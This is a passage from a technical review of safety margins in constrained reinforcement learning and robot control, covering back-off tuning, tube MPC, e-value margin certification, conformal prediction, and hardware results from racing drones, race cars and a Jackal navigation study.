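The algorithm aims for the target itself because a larger back-off would reduce performance unnecessarily. It chooses the factors by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks a promising next attempt. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) describes an earlier version that adjusted a single factor by bisection. Each new policy starts from the previous one, which shortens training. The examples needed at most 13 rounds.

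Because of the confidence bound, the observed success rate must be higher than the target. If the target is a 99 percent success rate at 99 percent confidence, no more than two of 1,000 simulated runs may fail, which means an observed success rate of at least 99.8 percent.

However, that confidence applies to one policy tested once. If the algorithm tests 13 policies that all fall just short of the target, and each has a 1 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 12 percent. This is another form of the optimizer's curse, and testing the final policy on a fresh set of runs would guard against it.

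### The cost of back-off in simulated plants

*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis et al., 2020) applies back-off to Q-learning, in which a neural network predicts the total future reward of each action. A separate network for each constraint predicts the worst value g will reach after a given action. The policy chooses the action with the highest predicted reward among those for which this worst value plus b is at most zero. The prediction of the worst value serves the same purpose as the stopping distance in the braking robot's barrier function.

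Each constraint has a single back-off for the whole run, and a root-finding method adjusts it until the simulated violation rate matches the target. Early in training the back-offs are negative, which loosens the constraints, and they rise toward zero as training continues.

Both groups simulated a bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce a pigment, with limits on the nitrate concentration and on the ratio of pigment to biomass. Pan and colleagues also simulated a chemical reactor with limits of 420 K on temperature and 800 litres on volume. The table shows the share of runs that stayed within all limits.

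| Test | Target | Without back-off | With back-off | Product lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, bioreactor with uncertain parameters | 99% | 51% | 100% | 2.4% |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, bioreactor model learned from data | 95% | 24% | 97% | 10.5% |
| Pan and colleagues, bioreactor | 99% | 18% | 99% | 1.8% |
| Pan and colleagues, chemical reactor | 90% | 56% | 91% | 22% |

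A high violation rate does not necessarily mean that preventing violations will greatly reduce performance. In Pan and colleagues' bioreactor, 82 percent of runs broke a limit without back-off, but preventing nearly all of these violations reduced the product by less than 2 percent. Most of the violations were probably small. In the chemical reactor, fewer runs broke a limit, but back-off reduced the product by 22 percent, and about one run in eleven still failed.

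Pan and colleagues also tested model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first command and plans again. MPC used the model's average parameters and broke a limit in 53 percent of bioreactor runs and 66 percent of chemical reactor runs. It had no back-off, so the comparison is better evidence for back-off than for Q-learning.

### When a back-off changes the errors

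The algorithm has to train and simulate again after each adjustment because the initial back-offs reflect the old policy's errors. Changing the back-offs changes the policy, which then visits different states and may encounter different errors.

Suppose σ is 2 cm without back-off and grows by 2 mm for each centimetre of back-off, because the floor gets rougher further from the wall. The first estimate is 4.7 cm, as before. At that distance σ is 2.9 cm, so the robot needs 6.8 cm. The next estimate is 7.8 cm, and later ones settle at 8.7 cm. If σ grew by 5 mm per centimetre, each estimate would be larger than the last, and no amount of back-off would be enough.

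Back-off can also reduce errors, for example if a robot that starts braking earlier also brakes more gently. Whether errors grow or shrink, the designer has to measure them under the policy the robot will use. A very large back-off can leave no policy that satisfies the constraints, as happened when As and colleagues reduced their race car's cost budget to zero.

### Back-off from a predicted variance

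Repeated simulation accounts for changes in the policy but not for errors in the simulator. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* that earlier back-off methods for reinforcement learning ignored the mismatch between model and plant. Their own method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts both the next state and the variance of that prediction. The variance is larger where the model has little data.

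If σ is the predicted standard deviation of g and ι is the allowed probability of a violation, their initial back-off is

b = σ√((1 − ι)/ι).

This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large deviation for any distribution with a finite variance. For ι = 1 percent, the back-off is 9.95σ. The robot beside the wall would need 19.9 cm, compared with 4.7 cm if its errors are known to be normally distributed.

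Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that such back-offs make policies too cautious, so they multiply the back-offs by factors between 0 and 1, which they tune in simulation. They divide the allowed risk among the constraints using Boole's inequality, but the formula for b covers only one step at a time, so the tuning also has to account for the length of the run.

The training reward also penalizes predicted variance to discourage the policy from entering states where the model is uncertain. SPiDR's disagreement penalty has a similar purpose. But the predicted variance depends on the data used to fit the model, so it does not grow if the plant changes later.

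### Tube model predictive control

Tube MPC calculates the back-off from a bound on the error instead of a probability. The planner plans a path as if there were no errors, and a feedback controller pulls the robot back toward that path. Suppose feedback removes 20 percent of the deviation e at each step, and a disturbance w adds at most 0.5 cm:

next e = 0.8e + w, with |w| ≤ 0.5 cm.

A robot that starts on the path always stays within 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5 cm of it. This formula is the discrete counterpart of the leak bound δ/λ. The positions the robot can reach form a tube around the path, and the planner keeps the whole tube within the limit by using a back-off of 2.5 cm. The planner also has to leave part of the motors' range unused so that the feedback controller can make its corrections.

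The bound applies at every step, so the same back-off works for a run of any length. If the bound also holds for every state and command, changing the plan cannot cause larger errors than the designer allowed for. But the tube, like the leak bound, allows for the largest disturbance lasting indefinitely. If feedback removed only 10 percent of the deviation per step, the robot would need a back-off of 5 cm, even if disturbances near 0.5 cm were rare.

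### Testing smaller margins while the robot runs

Trakas and colleagues instead choose the margin from data that the robot collects as it works. Their filter adds a margin c to the discrete barrier condition:

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state).

After each step, they measure the shortfall in h described earlier, which they call the barrier loss:

Y = max(0, h(predicted next state) − h(real next state)).

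When Y is at most c, the real robot satisfies the original barrier condition. The robot starts with a large fallback margin while the method tests several smaller candidates in parallel.

For each candidate c, the test tries to reject the hypothesis that the loss exceeds c with a probability of at least α at every step. The evidence E against this hypothesis starts at 1. After each step, the test multiplies it by

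1 + λ(α − Z),

where Z is 1 if the loss exceeded c and 0 otherwise. The constant λ determines how strongly each observation counts. (It is unrelated to the barrier constant.)

In an example by Trakas and colleagues, α is 0.1 and λ is 0.5. A step without an exceedance multiplies the evidence by 1.05, and an exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. The test certifies the candidate when the evidence reaches 20, which takes 62 consecutive steps without an exceedance, because 1.05⁶² is about 20.6. If the hypothesis is true, the evidence does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20.

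Statisticians call this kind of evidence an e-value. The robot can check it after every step and stop as soon as it reaches 20. With an ordinary significance test, repeatedly checking and stopping at the first favorable result would increase the error rate.

A single exceedance cancels the evidence from about 12 steps without one. If the loss exceeds a candidate on 5 percent of steps, certification takes roughly 180 steps on average. At 8 percent, the evidence tends to shrink even though the candidate meets the 10 percent limit. Trakas and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the evidence from several values of λ, because smaller values can detect a risk closer to the limit.

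### The assumptions behind a certificate

The method needs a fallback margin that is already known to be safe. Some available command must satisfy the barrier condition with this margin in every state, and the loss must never exceed it. The designer therefore still needs a worst-case bound, but the robot does not always have to use it.

A certificate means that the risk was below α at some point during the test. The risk may have risen since then if the robot has moved to a different state or the disturbances have changed, so the method needs a known bound on the increase. It uses a certified margin only if α plus this bound stays within a higher limit, α₀. Otherwise, the robot returns to a larger certified margin or to the fallback. The method regularly starts new tests so that its certificates reflect recent conditions.

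Trakas and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with α₀ = 30 percent, using 200 runs for each method and setting. In one setting, the tightest bounds on the increase in risk reduced the average margin to 52 percent of the fallback margin. Missions took 51.3 seconds on average, compared with 54.4 seconds when the robot kept the fallback margin throughout. With the loosest bounds, the robot kept 97 percent of the fallback margin and saved no measurable time.

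In the same setting, the robot violated the barrier condition at 7.4 percent of steps with the tightest bounds, which gave a smaller margin, and never with the fallback. A violation is not necessarily a collision, because h can fall faster than the condition allows and still be positive.

The method needs to know the maximum size of the disturbance, the distribution of its direction and a limit on how quickly the disturbance's distribution can change. The researchers could supply these because the evidence comes only from simulation. On a real robot, a designer would have to justify each of them.

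The guarantee also limits the risk at each step, which can be much lower than the risk over a whole run. With a limit of 1 percent per step, the probability of at least one exceedance in 100 steps could be as high as 63 percent. Keeping that probability below 1 percent over 1,000 steps requires a limit of about 1 in 100,000 per step. To certify this lower limit at the same 5 percent error level, the robot would need about 300,000 steps without an exceedance, which takes 100 minutes at 50 steps per second.

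### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a more common way to choose a margin from data without assuming a particular error distribution. The designer records errors in a set of calibration runs and uses one of the largest as the margin. With 99 independent errors and an allowed risk of 10 percent, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it has at most a 10 percent chance of exceeding the margin.

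That condition is hard to meet in control because the new margin changes the robot's behavior and therefore its errors. Online versions of the method adjust the margin after each observation, but they guarantee only an average exceedance rate over time, so the risk can be far above the limit in a narrow passage if it is lower elsewhere. The e-value method needs no calibration runs and limits the risk at every step, but it requires the fallback margin and the bound on changes in risk.

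Trakas and colleagues included two online conformal methods in their maze test. The risk exceeded 30 percent at some point in 99.5 percent of runs under the first method and in 65.5 percent under the second. This never happened with the e-value method. On average, however, the second conformal method performed almost the same as the best e-value version, with a mission time of 51.2 seconds and barrier failures at 8 percent of steps. The e-value method's main benefit was therefore avoiding periods of high risk.

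### A racing planner that adapts its track margins

Live data can also show that a margin is too large. In *Control-Informed Constraint Adaptation in Minimum-Time Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Racing*, Schwehn, Langmann and colleagues (2026) adjust the margins at the edges of a race track from lap to lap. Their planner looks for the fastest path within the track, initially excluding a fixed strip along each edge. A separate controller follows this path imperfectly, so the car may leave even more of the track unused.

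After each lap, the method compares the driven path with an ideal racing line computed in advance. Where the line runs close to one edge, the planner moves the boundary on that side. Where it runs near neither edge, the planner adjusts both sides. The simplest of the four rules that Schwehn and colleagues tried adds up the deviations from all earlier laps at each point on the track:

shift = λ · (deviation in lap 1 + deviation in lap 2 + …),

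where λ is now a scaling factor. The rule applies only where the latest deviation exceeds a threshold.

In a simulation of the Yas Marina Circuit, this rule reduced the typical distance from the racing line from 0.86 m to 0.41 m over five laps. The best lap took 114.91 seconds, about 1.5 percent less than the 116.70 seconds for the planner with fixed margins. The other rules were at least half a second slower than the best result. One of them, which smoothed the shifts between laps, lost some of its gain in the fifth lap because it overcompensated and the controller had difficulty following the new path.

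Schwehn and colleagues assume that most of the deviation is systematic and repeats at the same place on every lap. If the car always drives 30 cm further from the edge than planned, moving the planning boundary 30 cm outward gives the car the clearance the designer intended. The same shift is risky if the 30 cm was a random error that might go the other way on the next lap. They report lap times and distances from the racing line, but not the number of track-limit violations. The formula for the fastest rule also sets no upper limit on the shift.

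A few laps without a violation provide little information about random errors. Suppose a planner cut the margin in each corner to the largest error toward the track edge measured over five laps. If the errors are independent from lap to lap and come from the same distribution, the sixth lap's error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, so it exceeds the new margin with a probability of 1/6. On a track with 20 corners, if errors are also independent between corners, the probability of at least one violation on that lap is about 97 percent. Reducing the risk to 1 percent per corner would take 99 laps, and those laps would still not cover rain or worn tires.

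A robot may therefore still need margin that it has not used. A planner that reduces its margin after every lap without a violation will keep reducing it until a violation occurs. A more cautious planner would correct only the average error and keep enough margin for the variation around it. Even the average is uncertain after five laps, with a standard error of about 9 cm if individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 cm.

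## How much margin hardware experiments have needed

Few researchers have published enough measurements to show how much margin a real robot needed. The best evidence comes from racing, where leaving space or force unused slows the robot, and from one navigation study with 500 trials.

### Racing drones below their thrust limit

Foehn, Romero and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight*, flew a 0.8 kg drone around a course with seven gates. Using a load cell and test flights, they found that its rotors could lift about 4 times the drone's weight. They planned the real flights to use at most 3.3 or 3.15 times its weight, leaving 17.5 or 21 percent of the thrust in reserve.

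| Thrust used in the plan (multiple of weight) | Planned lap | Median measured lap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7.14 s | not flown |
| 3.15 | 6.27 s | 6.27 s |
| 3.3 | 6.10 s | 6.12 s |
| 3.6 | 5.81 s | not flown |

If the trend in the planned laps continues, a plan with the full thrust of 4 would take about 5.5 seconds, so the two margins made laps roughly 11 and 14 percent longer. Even with these margins, the slowest autonomous lap (6.35 seconds) was faster than the best lap by either of two professional pilots (6.39 seconds). The pilots' drone had the same thrust limit, but they used its full thrust less consistently.

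The measured lap times match the plan closely because the controller followed a timetable of target positions. The drone followed the planned path much less closely, with a root-mean-square position error of about 0.7 m. The plan allowed it to pass up to 0.3 m from each waypoint. Foehn and colleagues attribute the tracking error to uncorrected latency, a drag model that earlier work had checked only up to 5 m/s, and a flight controller tuned for human pilots. The spare thrust helped keep the drone controllable but did not provide any clearance from the gate frames.

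Romero, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight*, later flew the same type of drone without a fixed timetable. Their controller recalculates 100 times per second how fast to fly along a path, weighing progress against distance from the path. If the drone drifts off course, it can slow down to regain control and use more thrust later. It reached 60 km/h and flew faster laps than the drone with the timetable. They attribute this partly to better use of the thrust that the timetable had held back.

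They also tested how strongly the controller could favor progress. With a progress weight above 500, the real drone strayed too far from the middle of the gates and crashed into the frames. The weight has no physical unit, so this limit does not give a clearance in centimetres.

In Romero and colleagues' simulator, even the older controller could follow a plan that used all the available thrust, because there were no major disturbances. A designer who relied on those simulations would have concluded that the drone needed no thrust margin. The simulations were more informative about latency, which the researchers added deliberately. The older controller failed with a delay of 25 ms, while the new one still passed through the gates at 50 ms. At 60 km/h, a drone travels 42 cm in 25 ms and 83 cm in 50 ms.

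### Margins that change during a run

Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, used a safety filter to keep a human-piloted drone inside a virtual fence at more than 100 km/h. The filter repeatedly simulates a backup controller that brings the drone to a hover. Roughly speaking, h is the drone's smallest distance from the fence during this simulated maneuver. The filter then blends two commands:

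command = w · (pilot's command) + (1 − w) · (backup command), with w = 1 − e^(−βh).

With β = 1 per metre, for example, the pilot's command gets 99 percent of the weight at h = 5 m, 63 percent at 1 m and zero at the boundary. If the pilot pushes toward the fence as hard as the backup controller pushes away, the two commands cancel when w is one half, so the drone stops about 0.69 m from the fence. An ordinary barrier filter would let it creep up to the boundary.

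An earlier version tended to get stuck near the boundary when the model was wrong, so the researchers had tested it only in simulation. In the new version, the backup controller has to push the drone away from the fence, and the model includes the drone's delayed response to commands. The filter runs on a 10-gram microcontroller, but it restricts fast flight along the fence as well as toward it. For larger aircraft, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) presents similar fences but leaves hardware tests to future work.

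A margin can also follow the uncertainty in the model. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) describes a controller for miniature race cars that learns the errors of a simple car model from driving data. For each future step it predicts the car's position and the standard deviation σ of that prediction, in the direction where σ is largest. If r is half the track's width, the planned position must stay within

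r − kσ

of the centerline, where k depends on the required probability of staying on the track. At 95 percent, k is 2.45, so an uncertainty of 1 cm removes 2.45 cm from each side of the track. This is more than the 1.64σ required beside a single straight wall, because the formula allows for errors in every horizontal direction. *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (2017) had evaluated the approach in simulation before the hardware version.

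### Race cars that learn from earlier laps

In *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing* (2023), Xue, Zhu and colleagues let a car approach its limits gradually. Each short plan must end near states that the car passed through on earlier laps. The car completed those laps, so there is at least one known way to continue from each state. The controller also corrects its physics model with errors measured in similar situations. When it has few such measurements, it shrinks the correction and relies mostly on the physics model. An older version learned the whole model from data, so it had little to rely on when data was scarce.

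Xue and colleagues compared the two versions on one-tenth-scale cars. They varied how similar a past situation had to be before the controller used its data, and did ten runs of up to 20 laps for each setting. A run failed if the car went out of control or left the track.

| Data used | Version | Failed runs | Average lap time after 20 laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range | Older | 0 of 10 | 6.69 s |
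| Broad range | New | 0 of 10 | 6.82 s |
| Only very similar situations | Older | 5 of 10 | 6.53 s |
| Only very similar situations | New | 1 of 10 | 6.66 s |

The stricter data setting made both versions about 2.4 percent faster but led to failures. The lap times probably make the setting look better than it was, because a car that failed early had no 20th lap to include in the average. Five failures against one suggests a difference between the versions but doesn't establish it, since a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 14 percent of the time if both were equally likely to fail.

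The team then ran the new version on a full-size IndyLights race car. The car first drove three laps along the centerline at 10 m/s, then went faster and closer to the track edge on later laps. The track constraint in the published equations includes no extra margin. Xue and colleagues report no top speed, smallest clearance or violation count for this car, so the demonstration shows that the method can run at full scale but not how close to the edge the car can safely drive.

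### Five hundred trials with a Jackal

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation on a TurtleBot3 and tested it on a different robot, the wheeled Clearpath Jackal, which had to reach goals among obstacles. During training, coming within 40 cm of an obstacle counted as a collision, and every step within 50 cm added a cost, which encouraged a 10 cm margin. The constraint limited the average cost in the worst 10 percent of runs, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), rather than the average over all runs.

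| Result | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States that passed the safety check | 99.1% | 99.2% |

He et al. interpret the last row as evidence that the policy kept its safety margins on the real robot, but the collision rate rose almost fivefold, to 8 percent (40 collisions in 500 trials). The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the simulated rate varied considerably between training runs.

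The safety check and the collision rate measure different things. At each recorded state, the check calculates a range that contains every command the policy could give if its observations were slightly wrong. It then tries nine commands from this range in a simple motion model. The state passes if the robot stays more than 40 cm from every obstacle for one control interval. The check doesn't cover later intervals or motor delay, which He and colleagues mention as a difficulty on the real robot.

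The check also averages over states, so a score of 99.2 percent is compatible with collisions in about 8 percent of trials. A robot that eventually collides spends most of its run in no immediate danger, and 91.0 percent of states in the collision trials still passed. If all trials were equally long, the 9 percent that failed would make up 0.72 percent of all recorded states (9 percent of 8 percent), which is nearly all of the 0.8 percent that failed overall.

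### What a small number of trials can show

With 40 collisions in 500 trials, the Jackal's true collision rate in this test was probably between 6 and 11 percent, if the trials were independent. Most hardware experiments are far smaller. When a robot completes n independent trials without a violation, the highest violation rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

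| Trials without a violation | Highest compatible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The truck tests used three runs per setting. In the tests by As and colleagues, each policy had five trials on the race car and ten on the Go1. Foehn and colleagues timed four laps for each thrust setting. Tests this small cannot rule out frequent violations, even if none occur.

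Trials that share the same calibration, floor or obstacle layout also share errors, so they provide less evidence than the table suggests. Counting control steps instead of trials overstates the evidence even more. A controller running at 400 Hz takes 24,000 steps in a minute, but a badly calibrated sensor may affect all of them in the same way.

Comparing two margins takes even more trials. A researcher needs about 550 trials with each margin to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the larger one cuts the collision rate from 8 to 4 percent.

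Recording the closest approach in every trial makes a small experiment more informative. Suppose ten trials produce no violations, and their smallest clearances average 6 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If clearances are normally distributed, the true violation rate is below about 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. Using only the count of violations, the bound is 26 percent. Alan and colleagues published this kind of measurement for their truck, so their results show how narrowly each setting succeeded or failed.

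### Comparing the experiments

The table includes two earlier hardware tests for comparison. "NR" means not reported.

| Platform | Speed | Margin | Error | Violations | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing drone, fixed timetable (Foehn and colleagues) | About 17 m/s | 17.5% or 21% of thrust | About 0.7 m in position | NR | Laps about 11% or 14% longer (extrapolated) |
| Racing drone, flexible timing (Romero and colleagues) | Up to 17 m/s | No fixed thrust reserve | NR | Gate crashes at high progress weights, number NR | Faster than the fixed timetable |
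| Small race car, new version (Xue and colleagues) | NR | NR | NR | 0 or 1 failure in 10 runs, depending on the data setting | 2.4% longer laps at the setting without failures |
| Full-size race car (Xue and colleagues) | 10 m/s at first, top speed NR | NR | NR | NR | NR |
| Jackal (He and colleagues) | NR | 10 cm, encouraged in training | NR | Collisions in 8.0% of 500 trials | NR |
| Truck (Alan and colleagues) | 16 m/s | 2.2 to 25.4 m of extra following distance | Up to about 4 m/s² in acceleration | 4 of 9 settings failed | The extra distance itself |
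| Segway (Cosner and colleagues) | 1 m/s | 0.4 m | Assumed to be at most 0.4 m in position | Crossed the limit only without the margin | Up to 0.8 m of unused space |

Only the truck experiment varied a margin in physical units finely enough to show where it stopped working, between 3.54 and 4.34 m of extra following distance. Foehn et al. flew with two thrust margins, and both worked, so a smaller one might also have been enough. In simulation, collisions fell from 12 to 1.7 percent when He et al. made their policy more cautious by applying the constraint to the worst 10 percent of runs instead of the worst 90 percent, but they tested only the more cautious policy on the Jackal.

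The Jackal navigation study has enough trials to estimate a collision rate but tested only one margin. The drone racing study has a clear margin and measured the resulting loss of performance, but it has too few laps to estimate how often the drone would crash.

### A combined margin for the braking robot

A real robot can suffer several errors at once. The braking robot plans to stop from 1 m/s in 25 cm, and each of the following errors adds to that distance when it occurs alone:

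| Error | Extra distance |
|---|---|
| The brakes deliver 1.6 m/s² instead of 2 | 6.25 cm |
| The robot moves at 1.05 m/s instead of 1 | 2.56 cm |
| The brakes engage after 100 ms | 10.00 cm |
| The sensor overstates the distance by 2 cm | 2.00 cm |
| Sum | 20.81 cm |

When all four occur together, the distance the robot needs is

1.05 × 0.1 + 1.05²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.02 = 0.47 m.

The margin must therefore be 22 cm, slightly more than the sum, because the additional speed makes the robot travel further during the delay and weak brakes increase the extra distance it needs to stop. If the controller also checks the distance only 50 times per second, the robot can travel another 2.1 cm before it reacts.

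Some errors overlap instead of adding up. On a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.15, the tires limit braking to 1.47 m/s² even if the brakes could deliver 1.6. Only the lower limit matters, so the slippery floor raises the margin from 22 to 25 cm, excluding the allowance for sampling.

Engineers often combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a smaller total because random errors rarely all reach their largest values in the same direction. For the four errors in the table, the result is

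√(6.25² + 2.56² + 10² + 2²) = 12.2 cm.

This total is too small because latency delays braking on every approach, and the weak brakes and extra speed may also be the same every time. If all four errors were present, a robot with a 12.2 cm margin would hit the wall at 0.56 m/s.

Constant errors have to be added in full. Here the brakes, speed and latency together require 20 cm. If the sensor error varies between approaches with a standard deviation of 2 cm, three standard deviations add 6 cm, so the robot needs a margin of 26 cm to keep the probability of a violation at 0.13 percent per approach. If there were several independent random errors, the designer could combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares before adding the 20 cm.

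A designer who measures the constant errors can account for them in the model instead of the margin. This robot still can't brake any later, because its brakes are weak and its response is slow. Robots with better brakes or shorter delays can brake later, because they no longer need a margin sized for weaker brakes or longer delays.

A robot without these errors can pass the doorway 25 cm from the wall at 1 m/s. With all four errors, the highest safe commanded speed is 0.68 m/s, assuming the robot always moves 5 percent faster than commanded. A fixed margin of 22 cm would limit the commanded speed to 0.35 m/s, even though the braking and latency errors add less distance at lower speeds. Calculating the margin from the current speed therefore nearly doubles the safe speed through the doorway.

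### Moving a margin to another robot

A margin that works on one robot may fail on another, or on the same robot at a different speed. At 2 m/s, the braking robot plans to stop in 1 m. With the same 5 percent speed error, weak brakes, latency and sensor error, it actually needs 1.61 m, so the margin grows from 22 cm at 1 m/s to 61 cm. Doubling the speed doubles the distance lost to latency and quadruples the distance lost to weak brakes, while the sensor error stays at 2 cm.

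Even when expressed as a ratio, the margin needed depends on the speed and the robot. As a share of the planned stopping distance, it falls from 88 percent at 1 m/s to 61 percent at 2 m/s. As travel time at the planned speed, it rises from 0.22 to 0.30 seconds. Holding back 17.5 percent of the thrust gives Foehn and colleagues' drone a reserve of 0.7 times its weight. With the same percentage held back, a drone that can lift only twice its weight would have half that reserve against a disturbance of the same size relative to its weight.

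The Jackal test comes closest to a direct transfer because He and colleagues trained with one robot and deployed on another. The collision rate increased, so the simulated result did not carry over. Sensor noise and motor delays changed along with the robot, so the test does not isolate how much of the increase came from changing robots. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to run the same policy and margin on both physical robots and measure the errors of each.
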